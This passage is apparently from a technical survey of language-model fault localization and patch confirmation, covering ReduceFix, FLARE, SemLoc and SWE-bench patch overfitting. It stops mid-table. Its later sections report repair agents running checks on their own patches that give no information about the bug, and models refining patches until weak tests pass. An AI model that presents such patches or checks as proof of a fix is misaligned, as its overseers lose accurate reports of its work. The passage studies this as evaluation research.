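Delta debugging is best known for reducing the input that makes a program fail, as *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes. In one early case, printing a certain web page crashed the Mozilla browser. Delta debugging cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 runs, and the user actions from 95 to three in 39 runs. A critique can use the reduced input as a short example that a reader can follow by hand, though the input doesn't show which line of code is at fault.

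Shortening the failing input may also help a model repair the program. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents ReduceFix, which was tested on 200 faulty contest programs whose failing inputs had a median size of over 1 MB. A language model writes a ddmin script for each task's input format. The script deletes parts of the input for up to 60 seconds, keeping a deletion only if the faulty program and a correct one still give different answers. The scripts shortened the input for 95% of the programs, by 89.1% on average. Asking the model to write a shorter failing input directly worked for only 40%.

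The researchers then asked four models for up to ten patches per program:

| Programs repaired within ten attempts | No failing input | Full input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B-chat | 8.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Every model did better with the reduced input than with the full one, but the stronger models did only slightly better with it than with no input. For DeepSeek-V3, that last difference was one program out of 200. The training data of all four models ends by June 2024, so newer models may handle long inputs better. In one example, a small model added only a superficial guard when given the full 3 MB input, but added the missing loop when the input was cut to three lines.

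ReduceFix needs a correct program to compare with, but that program doesn't have to resemble the faulty one. A passing version that a model wrote from scratch could work, even though its diff is useless for delta debugging.

*SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit when models translate COBOL programs into C. It reduces the failing inputs and removes duplicates before the last round of repair. Without this step, the average share of tests passed fell from 72% to 59% for GPT-4o-mini, and by 9 to 10 points for three other models. The step comes only before the last round because reduction can switch to a different bug. If a program crashes on both "abc" and "ab" for separate reasons, the reducer shortens the first input to the second, and the model never receives the input that triggers the original bug.

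Shortening a failing test can change the symptom even when the defect stays the same. Test E, with paid orders of 10 and 20 and a refunded order of 30, returns 30 instead of 15. If the reducer accepts any wrong result, it drops the order of 10, and the remaining two orders cause a division by zero. The shorter test still runs line 5, but its error message points to line 9. If the reducer must preserve the wrong return value, it can't shorten test E, because every shorter list that the task allows either passes or crashes.

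## Language models that name the faulty line

A language model can use the meaning of a variable name such as `count`, which coverage, mutation and delta debugging ignore because they work from test results. In the six-line version of `average_paid`, coverage ranks lines 2 to 6 equally. A model that reads the code together with the task description can work out, without running anything, that `count` should be the number of paid orders, that a refund shouldn't lower it, and that line 5 must therefore be wrong.

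In recent measurements, models named the right line from 50% to nearly 100% of the time. Much of the difference seems to come from what the researchers gave the models to read.

### Inputs and outputs

| Kind of localizer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Program with numbered lines, sometimes the task description | One line or a short ranked list, often with reasons |
| Prompted model with tests | Numbered program, passing tests, failing tests and error messages | One line or a short ranked list, often with reasons |
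| Agent | Program, plus tools for fetching code or running it | A location and an explanation, after several steps |
| Small trained localizer | Program, plus numbers from inside a language model | A score for every line |

In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted each model to act as an algorithm teacher whose student had written a failing program. The model had to explain the program's purpose, list the lines that might be faulty, compare them, and rank them from most to least suspicious, with a reason for each.

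They also had to number the lines, because otherwise models sometimes skipped blank lines, comments and header lines when counting and gave the wrong number for the right line. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) guarded against the same mistake by asking for the text of the faulty line as well as its number.

AutoFL, which Kang, An and Yoo published in 2024, is an early agent. According to Daxerer and colleagues, it lets a language model retrieve the classes and methods that the failing tests covered, and ranks methods, not lines. PingFL, a later agent, inserts print statements into suspicious methods and reruns the failing tests. Earlier models were bad at operating a debugger, a tool that pauses a program to let the user inspect its variables. Daxerer and colleagues cite InspectCoder, a repair system whose success rate was 67.9% when an intermediate layer handled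 the debugger and 25.7% when the model used it directly.

### FLARE's diagnostic model

The small localizer inside FLARE doesn't write any text. Yao and colleagues built it on two earlier findings: language models tend to be less confident where they write buggy code, and their errors cluster in certain kinds of token, such as keywords and identifiers. It scores a program in five steps:

1. Parse the program into syntactic units, such as names, operators, keywords and constants.
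2. Give each unit a probability. A language model writes in tokens, which often split a name into pieces, so `max_retries` may consist of `max`, `_` and `retries`. If the generator gave these pieces probabilities of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7, the unit gets their product, 0.63.
3. Turn each unit's text, type and probability into a list of 512 numbers.
4. Feed the whole sequence to an encoder, a neural network that reads the program in both directions, and compute one score per unit from its output.
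5. Give each line the highest score among its units.

The encoder reads the whole program, so `count -= 1` on line 5 of `average_paid` could look suspicious partly because of `count += 1` on line 8.

The training data, from Collu-Bench, marks the first buggy token of each program. Let s_j be the score of unit j, and let j* be the unit that contains the marked token. Training minimizes

−log( exp(s_j*) / Σ exp(s_m) ),

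where the sum runs over all units in the program. This pushes the marked unit's score up relative to every other unit's. The model therefore learns to find one bug per program, the earliest, and not to list them all. Training on 10,504 programs took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Taking the maximum matters because a defect is often in a single unit. Suppose the three units of `count -= 1` score 0.1, 2.9 and 0.3. The line's maximum is 2.9, but its average is 1.1, and in a longer line the faulty operator's score would affect the average even less. Yao and colleagues found that FLARE also repaired fewer programs when they used the average.

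The localizer receives neither the task description nor the test results. The task can influence its ranking only through the generator's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Yao and colleagues compared it with four other methods on the 100 hand-labelled LiveCodeBench programs and the 300 held-out Collu-Bench programs.

| Localizer | Trained on line or token labels | LiveCodeBench Top-1 | LiveCodeBench Top-10 | Collu-Bench Top-1 |
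|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | yes | 67% | 89% | 93.3% |
| LLMAO | yes | 63% | 87% | 89.0% |
| Bug Attention Probe | no | 54% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Direct prompting | no | 51% | 79% | 59.7% |
| FlexFL | no | 38% | 76% | 40.3% |

LLMAO adds trainable layers to a language model so that it predicts which lines are buggy. FlexFL uses a language model to refine the output of conventional localizers.

The Bug Attention Probe, by Stein and colleagues, needs no line labels. A frozen language model reads the program, and a small attention layer on top learns only to tell buggy programs from correct ones. The layer assigns a weight to each token, and Stein and colleagues add up the weights on each line to locate the bug, reasoning that the tokens that help most in detecting a bug are often the bug itself. The probe averaged about 35% Top-1 accuracy over eight datasets in Python, Java and C.

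The comparison suggests that FLARE does better on Collu-Bench because those programs resemble its training data. The two methods trained on location labels gain 26 points there, while the other three gain 2 to 9. Therefore, 67% is the better estimate for new programs.

FLARE's lead over direct prompting is less informative than it looks. The model was prompted to find lines that might contain "hallucinations", such as nonexistent functions or fabricated information, but line 5 of `average_paid` contains no such error. The model also received no task description or failing test.

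### Planted defects in short programs

Daxerer and colleagues gave their models a much better prompt, in October 2026, and nearly reached the maximum score. They planted 610 one-line defects in 144 correct LeetCode solutions, drawn about equally from easy, medium and hard problems. The faulty programs had a median length of 12 to 14 lines, depending on the type of defect. There were five types:

- a number that is off by one;
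- a wrong arithmetic operator;
- wrong logic, such as a swapped "and" and "or" or an added negation;
- a wrong variable;
- a constant returned in place of a computed value.

The defect in the six-line `average_paid`, a -1 that should be 0, would count as off by one.

They then rewrote every program in five ways that leave its behavior unchanged:

| Rewriting | What it does | Median change in length |
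|---|---|---|
| Rename | Replaces variable names with single letters | 0% |
| State and literals | Replaces numbers with equivalent expressions and splits up statements | +71% |
| Control flow | Unrolls `for` loops into explicit iterators, wraps conditions in double negations, adds dead code | +169% |
| Distractors | Adds conditions that are always true, dead code and irrelevant warning comments | +400% |
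| Maximal mix | Chains 14 such steps and moves some code into helper functions | +450% |

The study included a rewritten program only if its correct version still passed every test and its faulty version failed at the same assertion as before. Of the 3,050 rewritten programs, 3,022 met both conditions.

The study tested three models, OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.8. The models received the problem description and the numbered program, and were told that the program contained one injected bug. They had no access to the tests. In the first setting, they had no tools. In the second, they could choose to run scripts and step through the program in a debugger. In the third, they had the same tools and were instructed to gather evidence with them before deciding. The study comprises 65,376 runs.

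The table gives Top-1 accuracy, with the cost of 1,000 runs in US dollars in brackets. An answer counts as correct if it names any line of the faulty statement. Requiring the exact line lowers some scores on rewritten programs.

| Model and programs | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6, original | 98.2% (0.22) | 98.1% (0.25) | 98.9% (1.26) |
| Luna 6, rewritten | 96.7% (0.32) | 98.2% (0.38) | 98.8% (1.60) |
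| Qwen 3.8, original | 98.8% (4.76) | 98.9% (11.60) | 99.1% (15.68) |
| Qwen 3.8, rewritten | 97.9% (7.65) | 99.1% (18.92) | 99.2% (26.06) |
| Sol 6.1, original | 99.9% (2.86) | 99.8% (4.35) | 99.8% (11.81) |
| Sol 6.1, rewritten | 99.9% (3.41) | 99.9% (5.30) | 99.9% (13.98) |

So few errors were left that a gain of one or two points removes a large share of them. On the rewritten programs, encouraging Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 to use the tools removed 63% and 61% of their errors. Across the three models, it also multiplied tokens by 15 to 27, time by 5 to 8, and cost by 3 to 5. Sol 6.1 gained nothing from it, since it had almost no errors to remove.

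Choosing a stronger model worked better than adding a debugger. Sol 6.1 without tools took about five seconds per program and beat both other models even when they had tools. When encouraged to use tools, Luna 6 took 47 seconds per program but cost about half as much as Sol 6.1.

The debugger seems to have contributed little. When the tools were optional, the models used it in at most 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran a short script instead. Luna 6 used no tool in 88% of these runs, yet its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. About half of that rise came from runs without any tool use, so some of the apparent tool effect did not come from running the program. Daxerer and colleagues warn that this breakdown is hard to interpret because the models chose when to use tools.

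Most of the scripts only printed outputs. Between 1% and 26% of them, depending on the model, compared a result with an expected value, even though every problem description contains worked examples. A pipeline could run those examples automatically and put the results in the prompt.

### Real bugs, with and without tests

Results are much weaker on SemBugs, the collection of 809 real Python bugs. Yang and colleagues first gave four models only the function, with its lines numbered. Then they asked again in a separate call, with the passing tests, the failing tests and their error messages, and a version of the function in which every assignment creates a new variable name.

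| Top-1 accuracy on SemBugs | Function alone | With tests and errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.4% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | 75.1% |
| Average | 50.0% | 82.0% |

Tests and errors added 32 points on average. The best coverage formula reached 16.2% with the same tests, so giving the tests to a language model worked much better than counting which lines they ran.

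Models also did well on the 185 programs with coverage collapse, where coverage-based methods do worst. When they had the tests, they ranked the faulty line first in 87.2% of cases, slightly more often than in SemBugs as a whole. Ochiai did so in 2.2%. A model can compare what a line computes with what the test expects, so it doesn't matter much that every test runs the same lines.

Conditions that were too broad or too narrow were the hardest defects for the models to locate, as they were for coverage. Given only the function, the models had a Top-1 accuracy of 21.9% on one kind and 24.5% on the other, compared with 61.5% on wrong binary operators. This makes sense, because `if refunded:` and `if refunded or price > 25:` are both reasonable code, and you need the requirements to tell which is right. When the models were also given tests and errors, accuracy on both kinds rose to about 65%.

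Error messages can also mislead a model. GPT-5.5 had both the test and the error message for `keepCallout`, the chart tooltip function, but it listed line 5, where the test crashes, before the faulty guard on line 2. This is the same mistake as blaming line 9 of `average_paid` for dividing by zero.

The experiment can't show which part of the extra input helped, because the tests, the errors and the renamed variables were all added at once. The tests were also unusually informative, with an average of 19.5 per program, of which 5.1 failed. A developer with two or three public tests would probably benefit less.

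### Why the scores are so far apart

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 found 98.8% of the planted defects without tools in Daxerer and colleagues' study, but 44.4% of the SemBugs defects from the function alone in Yang and colleagues' study. Because the same model shows such a large difference, better models in the first study are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between 99% and 50%. Daxerer and colleagues let Qwen reason at length before answering, while Yang and colleagues turned that off. This could explain a good part of the gap, but neither study measures how much.

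The task description probably matters a lot too. A LeetCode problem states exactly what the program must return, while a function from a GitHub project often comes with only a name and perhaps a comment, and nothing about what it should do in unusual cases. Yang and colleagues' results on QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms, support this explanation. The models' top-1 accuracy rose only from 71.0% with the function alone to 72.2% with tests and errors added. A model that recognizes a standard sorting or search algorithm doesn't need to be told what it should compute. With only 33 programs, though, the exact figures are uncertain.

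Planted and real bugs also differ, but less than usual in this comparison, because each SemBugs defect lies inside a single expression and the edits are about as small as the planted ones. However, the model used to screen out fixes that couldn't be inferred from the code was given the corrected function and the developer's commit message, so it may have kept some bugs whose fixes can't be inferred from the code alone.

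Results from Daxerer and colleagues suggest that line count alone isn't the problem, even though SemBugs functions average 35.5 lines. The distractors made their programs five times as long but lowered accuracy by at most a point. This isn't conclusive, because the distractors were dead code, which is easier to ignore than real logic.

The prompt also specifies that the program contains one injected bug. This means that the program is wrong, that one line is at fault, and that the bug is a small change to otherwise correct code. On `average_paid`, a model could check each line for a small edit that would fix the function and stop at line 5, without checking whether the whole approach is mistaken. A critic that reviews new programs has none of this information, and some of the programs it reviews will be correct.

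Somebody labelling a generator's failures has the task description and at least one failing test, which is more than either study provided in a single prompt. But the defects may be missing code or a wrong algorithm, and there may be several. Of the studies discussed here, only Yao and colleagues' tested localizers on failures that models had produced without being asked to, and the model they prompted to find the faults saw neither the task nor a test. It is still an open question how well a strong model would do on such failures if given both.

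### Earlier models on Java and novice programs

Two studies from 2025 used weaker models and found the same dependence on context. Xiao and colleagues gave four models Java files from HumanEval-Java, a set of 163 bugs that people planted in short programs, and from the real projects in Defects4J. The table shows the share of single calls that returned exactly the labelled lines.

| Model | HumanEval-Java, code only | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J, code and bug report |
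|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.9% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.2% | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.0% | 3.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

The exact-set rule accounts for only part of the drop in scores from planted to real bugs. Gemini's precision also fell from 72.1% to 13.4%, and adding the bug report raised it to 40.9%. A bug report describes in ordinary language what went wrong, so it serves much the same purpose as the failing tests in SemBugs.

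Xiao and colleagues sent each prompt 13 times. On HumanEval-Java, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3 typically returned the same lines in every call. Gemini was less consistent, with a median agreement of 72% between pairs of calls, but it was right more often. Keeping only the labels that a model gives consistently can therefore preserve wrong ones, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every call.

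Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on programs by beginners, 503 from each of three collections. On Codeflaws, a set of C programs, OpenAI's o3 ranked 99 faults first and 291 in the top five, while the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked 100 first and 240 in the top five. DeepSeek-R1 ranked the most faults first, at 110. Coverage-based localization with Ochiai ranked 13 first, and mutation-based localization ranked 3 first.

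The prompts contained the program but no problem description or tests. In one example, the model had to guess a program's purpose from variables called `n`, `m` and `h` and an array `s`. It correctly pointed to a loop that stopped one step early. Still, the missing description may be one reason o3's better reasoning gave it no advantage at the first rank.

It can't be the full explanation, because o3 ranked the faulty line first for 312 faults in Condefects, a set of Java programs, with the same kind of prompt. The two collections differ in language, origin and type of problem, so it is hard to say what made the Java programs so much easier.

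### Memorized programs and harmless rewriting

A model may also find a defect because it remembers the correct program. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo about problem 443-A on Codeforces, the source of the Codeflaws programs. The model gave its title and described the task, which is to count the distinct letters in a string. (Asked about Codeflaws itself, it wrongly described a set of security vulnerabilities.)

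Using recent problems prevents memorization only until newer models train on them. Condefects uses programs from September 2023 to reduce overlap with training data, but a table by Xu and colleagues lists o3's training data as running to June 2024, so it could include these programs. Their third collection, BugT, comes from a university's internal network and couldn't have been in any model's training data. The strongest models stayed accurate even on its hardest problems. But Xu and colleagues suggest that BugT is less complex than the other two collections, so we can't tell from its results how much memorization helped on those.

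Daxerer and colleagues' LeetCode problems date from before July 2024 and come from a collection meant for training code models. The planted defects are new, but the correct solutions are public, so a model that has memorized one could compare it with the program in the prompt. Renaming the variables, which makes a word-for-word comparison harder, left only 40% of the original four-token sequences intact, but accuracy didn't fall. So the models weren't relying on exact text, though they could still have identified the problem from its unchanged description.

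SemBugs gives another reason to doubt that memorization fully explains how well models locate faults. Its bug fixes date from 2005 to 2021 and come from public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, so the corrected functions may well be in the training data. GPT-5.5 still missed more than a third of the defects when given only the function.

Earlier models became much worse at locating faults when code was rewritten without changing its behavior. Haroon and colleagues, whose results Daxerer and colleagues summarize, gave ten models the source code and a specification in about 750,000 localization tasks. After such rewriting, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found in the original programs. In Daxerer and colleagues' own study, accuracy fell by 1.5 points for Luna 6, by 0.9 for Qwen 3.8, and not at all for Sol 6.1.

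Newer models account for some of this change. Most of Haroon and colleagues' models dated from March 2025. Daxerer and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models predict the output of Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Earlier models got 46% to 81% right, and recent reasoning models got 93% to 98%. A model that can trace a program reliably relies less on familiar names and layout.

But the two studies also measured different things. Haroon and colleagues' programs averaged 250 lines, and their 78% counts only faults that a model had found in the original. Counting this way can produce a loss even if rewriting has no effect. Suppose a model finds the fault in a random 60% of attempts, whether or not the program has been rewritten. It would then miss, in the rewritten programs, 40% of the faults it had found in the originals. Daxerer and colleagues compared average accuracy before and after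 rewriting, so chance successes on either version cancel out.

The remaining errors in their study have a fairly specific cause, double negation. Accuracy dropped clearly only under the two kinds of rewriting that add double negations to conditions. Luna 6's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 94.4% under the maximal mix. About 70% of the new errors by Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 named a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines.

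In `average_paid`, this rewriting would turn line 4 into `if not (not refunded):`. The condition is correct but odd, and a model that knows somebody has injected a bug, perhaps by adding a negation, may well pick it over the subtraction on line 5. Running the program shows that the condition works correctly, and access to tools removed most of these errors. Daxerer and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to check which lines models name in the new errors before blaming a drop in accuracy on memorization.

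## Confirming a suspected line by patching it

When a model puts the crash line of `keepCallout` first, its answer looks just like a correct one. A localizer's answer is only a hypothesis, but the tests can check it:

1. Replace the suspected statement and leave the rest of the program unchanged.
2. Rerun every test, including those that passed before.
3. Accept the line if every failing test now passes and no passing test fails.

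The replacement is called a *counterfactual patch* because it shows what the tests would have done if that statement had been different. Mechanical mutants serve the same purpose, but a mutation tool tries many edits on every line, while here a language model writes one edit for a line it has some reason to suspect.

The check works only with tests that failed on the original program. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, took the checks that repair agents had run on their own patches and replayed them on the original buggy code. Of the 2,548 passing results they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about the bug. In their example, an agent repairs a date-formatting routine and then checks that the output is a string, which was already true before the repair.

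### Five outcomes of a patch

SemLoc, the localizer by Yang and colleagues, sorts patches into five classes. Each one has an example in the nine-line `average_paid`, where tests D and E fail:

| Class | Test results after the patch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | every failing test passes, no passing test fails | line 5: `pass` |
| Secondary | some but not all failing tests pass, no passing test fails | line 9: `return total / max(count, 1)` |
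| Regressing | a failing test passes, but a passing test fails | line 8: `count += 2` |
| Irrelevant | no failing test passes | line 9: `return total / count if count else 0` |
| PatchInvalid | the program doesn't parse, import or run | line 5: `count -=` |

Only a Primary patch confirms a suspected line. The Secondary example makes test D pass because it divides 10 by 1, which happens to be right, but test E still returns 30.

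The other outcomes can still help rank suspects. *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (Lou, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2019) presents ProFL, which reorders a coverage ranking of Java methods using the test results of automatically generated patches. For the Defects4J bug Closure-61, coverage ranked the faulty method fourth. A patch to that method made two of the three failing tests pass, although it broke about 400 others, while patches to the three methods ranked above it fixed none of the failing tests. ProFL ranked the faulty method first for 161 of 395 bugs, compared with at most 117 for earlier coverage and mutation techniques. When the researchers replaced the repair patches with ordinary mutants, the number fell to 141.

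### From a stated property to a patch

To choose which lines to patch, SemLoc first gives a language model the numbered function, the passing tests, and the failing tests with their errors. The model returns a few candidate lines and some *constraints*, which are properties the program should have at a particular point, such as after an assignment or at a return. SemLoc inserts each constraint into the program as a check that records a violation without stopping the test.

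SemLoc then runs the tests and counts how many failing and passing tests violate each constraint. These counts form a spectrum based on constraint violations instead of line executions, so SemLoc can score the constraints with the Ochiai formula.

Yang and colleagues demonstrate this on the softmax function that adds the largest input to every number instead of subtracting it. For the inputs 1 and 2, the shifted values should be −1 and 0, but the faulty function gets 3 and 4. Its output is still correct. For the inputs 400 and 401, it gets 801 and 802, whose exponentials are too large for an ordinary floating-point number, so the output is meaningless.

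The example has two passing and two failing tests. They violate two of the constraints:

| Constraint | Failing tests that violate it | Passing tests that violate it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is valid | 2 | 0 | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1 |
| No shifted value is above zero | 2 | 2 | 2/√(2 × 4) = 0.71 |

The output constraint perfectly separates the passing tests from the failing ones, but it only describes the symptom. The constraint on the shifted values, which describes the cause, scores lower because small inputs also violate it without affecting the result. This is another case of coincidental correctness.

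SemLoc decides between the suspected lines by patching them. It starts with the highest score, which is at the return, and asks the model to replace the statement there. No failing test passes with this patch, so SemLoc labels it Irrelevant. To save requests, SemLoc ignores any constraint that a passing test violates, so it then skips the one on the shifted values. But in a separate step it always patches the model's own top candidate, which here is line 5, where the function shifts the inputs. The model writes this patch using the skipped constraint as a guide, and all four tests pass, so line 5 moves to the top of the ranking.

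A constraint can also separate lines that always run together, as in the six-line version of `average_paid`. A constraint after line 5 could require that `count` equal the number of paid orders so far. Tests C, D and E violate it, so it scores 0.82. A constraint at the return requiring `count` to be above zero scores only 0.71, because test E satisfies it. But test C passes despite violating the higher-scoring constraint, so SemLoc would skip that constraint, and line 5 would get a patch only if that line was the model's top candidate.

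On the 185 SemBugs programs with coverage collapse, constraint violations alone ranked the faulty line first in 40.9% of cases, compared with 2.2% for Ochiai coverage and 7.0% for Daikon, a tool that infers properties without a language model. Daikon can only generalize from what the program did in passing runs, while a language model can generate constraints that describe what the program should do.

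However, when Yang and colleagues ran the same constraints on the fixed programs, they found that 51.9% of the constraints that failing tests had violated did not describe the intended behavior. One faulty function, `heapify`, computes `(size/2)-1` where it should round down with `size//2`. The model wrote one constraint with the correct formula and another requiring the result to differ from `size/2 - 1`, which the correct program also violates whenever `size` is even. Seventeen failing tests violated the wrong constraint and only nine violated the correct one.

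The patch guided by the wrong constraint still repaired the function. SemLoc uses a constraint only to help choose a line and to give the model a hint, and the tests determine whether the patch works. Across the dataset, Primary patches were at the faulty line about as often when their constraint was wrong (89.5%) as when it was right (90.7%).

### Confirmed answers and confident answers

None of this made the ranking more accurate. SemLoc put the faulty line first in 81.4% of SemBugs runs, while a single question with the same inputs did so in 82.0%, and the difference was not significant for any of the four models. The single question had higher Top-5 accuracy, at 96.0% compared with 93.4%. SemLoc also used two to three times as many tokens and needed about three seconds of test runs per program.

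With confirmation, a developer knows which answers to trust. Yang and colleagues compared it with the confidence that the models stated in the single-question setting, trusting an answer if its stated confidence was at least 0.9.

| Signal | First answers trusted | Trusted answers that were correct | Wrong answers left untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch confirms the line | 68.4% | 93.6% | 76.5% |
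| Stated confidence of at least 0.9 | 76.2% | 84.1% | 33.1% |

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 0.96, 93.1% of the trusted answers were correct, but only 14.5% of all answers were still trusted.

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, was an exception. Its confident answers were correct 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.7% for confirmed ones, and checking confidence also caught more of the wrong answers (59.7% compared with 43.8%). The advantage of patching over asking the model how confident it is may therefore shrink as models improve, though one model is little evidence for a trend. A confirmed answer still comes with a working patch and test results that others can inspect.

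The check also corrected some answers that named the symptom instead of the cause. For `keepCallout`, GPT-5.5 had ranked the crash line first, but the patch to that line broke four passing tests. A patch to the guard on line 2 made every test pass, so SemLoc moved line 2 to the top. Such corrections were rare and were partly offset by mistakes. With GPT-5.5, patching improved the first answer in 21 runs and made it worse in 20.

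The 93.6% also depends on how accurate the localizer was. The check confirmed the model's top candidate in 76.9% of runs when it was correct and in 19.9% when it was wrong. At the same rates, if only half of the top candidates were correct, about 79% of the confirmed ones would be correct. Using the check on harder failures would therefore probably produce more false labels among the confirmed lines.

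### Wrong patches that pass

A wrong line can pass the check when the tests are weak. Without test E, the patch `return total / max(count, 1)` on line 9 of `average_paid` would make test D pass and break no other test. It would be a Primary patch, and SemLoc would confirm the symptom line. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) defines an *overfitting patch* as an incorrect patch that passes all available tests because those tests are too weak.

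Such patches are common even when developers wrote the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three repair tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with the original fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. Generated tests also exposed a difference in behavior from the developer's fix in 29.6% of the accepted patches. In a sample of 77 patches with such differences, the researchers judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

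*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the same benchmark's tests and rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. One task involved sending a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other values to text.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the SWE-ABS team initially found added tests tied to details of the developer's fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. The team revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but the number of rejected patches still depends on the judgments built into the new tests.

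These figures describe patches to whole projects, so they don't give an error rate for a one-statement patch to a short function. They also measure whether the patch is correct, not whether it is in the right place. In one of Wang, Pradel and Liu's examples, a check for imaginary coordinates in the SymPy mathematics library wrongly rejected valid points when automatic evaluation was switched off. A repair tool skipped the check in that mode, which let invalid points through. The developers instead corrected the condition inside the check. A label taken from the tool's patch would point to the right code, but a critique based on it would give the wrong explanation.

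The reverse also happens, as with the repair of `average_paid` that recounts the paid orders on line 9. SemLoc's results suggest this is most likely when a constraint describes a variable just after its definition, where a patch can compensate for an earlier fault. Only 51.7% of the Primary patches that these constraints led to were at the faulty line, compared with 97.3% for constraints at the end of a branch.

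Giving the patch writer more attempts could make false confirmations more common. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) concludes that refining patches against tests may resolve some additional issues but increases overfitting. Wu and colleagues report results from such an experiment, in which models revised patches until they passed model-written tests. Among the passing patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of 229 (21.8%) failed the withheld tests before refinement, and 64 of 251 (25.5%) failed them afterwards. SemLoc asks for only one patch per constraint and one for the top candidate. A pipeline that kept trying until some patch passed would probably confirm more correct lines but also more wrong ones.

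Withholding some tests from the patch writer and running them only at the end would catch some of these errors. If the model saw only tests A to D, the `max(count, 1)` patch would fail test E. This requires a suite with enough tests to withhold some, such as the strong tests available when mining training data.

### Correct lines that stay unconfirmed

A failed patch is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The published percentages imply that about 55% of SemLoc's unconfirmed first answers were correct, so a developer should recheck an unconfirmed line rather than assume it is fine.

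Sometimes the model finds the right line but can't write the repair. SemLoc uses the same model for both tasks, and 5.3% of its patches didn't parse, import or run. Even when the top candidate was the faulty line, the patch made no failing test pass in 10.9% of runs. A critic could still use such a line, because someone can see that `count` shouldn't fall after a refund even if they don't know what to write instead.

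A second defect can also block confirmation. Suppose a sixth test, which expects 10.50, is added for the version of `average_paid` whose line 7 drops the cents. Replacing line 5 with `pass` repairs D and E but not the sixth test, and correcting line 7 repairs only the sixth test. Both patches are Secondary, although both lines are wrong. Accepting Secondary patches would confirm both lines, but the `max(count, 1)` patch would then also confirm line 9, which is correct. Grouping the failing tests by suspected cause and requiring a patch to repair a whole group could avoid this, but the label would then also depend on the grouping.

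### What a filter on confirmed lines keeps

Keeping only confirmed lines has the same drawback as keeping only programs that a mutant repairs: it changes which kinds of defect the dataset contains. Yang and colleagues don't report confirmation rates by type of defect, but the Top-1 accuracies already differ widely:

| SemBugs defect | Programs | SemLoc | Single question, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
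| Wrong operand | 39 | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| Wrong unary operator | 96 | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Wrong number | 59 | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| Swapped arguments | 33 | 73.2% | 74.8% |
| Condition too broad | 88 | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| Condition too narrow | 82 | 58.1% | 65.4% |

The two kinds of wrong condition make up 21% of SemBugs but only about 16% of SemLoc's correct first answers, so they would be underrepresented among confirmed lines even if the patch check confirmed every kind of defect equally often. If conditions are also harder for models to patch, their share would be even lower.

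Older repair tools showed a similar bias. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) compared the Defects4J bugs that 14 repair tools had fixed with those they hadn't. Coverage ranked the faulty code higher for the correctly fixed bugs, while bugs for which no tool had produced a passing patch tended to be poorly localized. Most of those tools used coverage to decide where to patch, which partly explains the pattern. SemLoc also depends on localization, since it tries patches only at locations indicated by the model's candidates and constraints.

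Collecting more programs with wrong conditions would restore their share of the dataset but would not bring back the difficult cases, because the confirmed conditions would still be only those that the model could locate and repair with one statement.

The discarded answers are therefore worth sampling. On SemBugs, a filter that kept only confirmed lines would discard a correct first answer in about 17 of every 100 runs. A person could label some of the unconfirmed programs, concentrating on conditions and on patches that fixed only some of the failing tests. A stronger model could also write new patches for the same suspected lines. If these confirmed many of the lines, the first patch writer was probably the problem, but the new patches would also have to pass the withheld tests to rule out overfitting to the visible ones.

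## Turning a located defect into a critic's training target

When a patch confirms line 5 of `average_paid`, a developer has a line number and a working repair. A critic has to write sentences about code, so somebody must still turn that result into text the critic can learn from. The whole pipeline has five steps:

1. Collect programs that a generator wrote and that fail the strong tests.
2. Localize the defect in each program.
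3. Confirm the suspected line with a patch, and run some withheld tests at the end.
4. Write down the location and a claim about what is wrong there.
5. Filter out records with a doubtful location, or with a claim that the critic could not work out from what it will see.

### The record for `average_paid`

The table shows a full record for test D, next to a target that describes only the symptom.

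| Field | Target for the cause | Symptom-only target |
|---|---|---|
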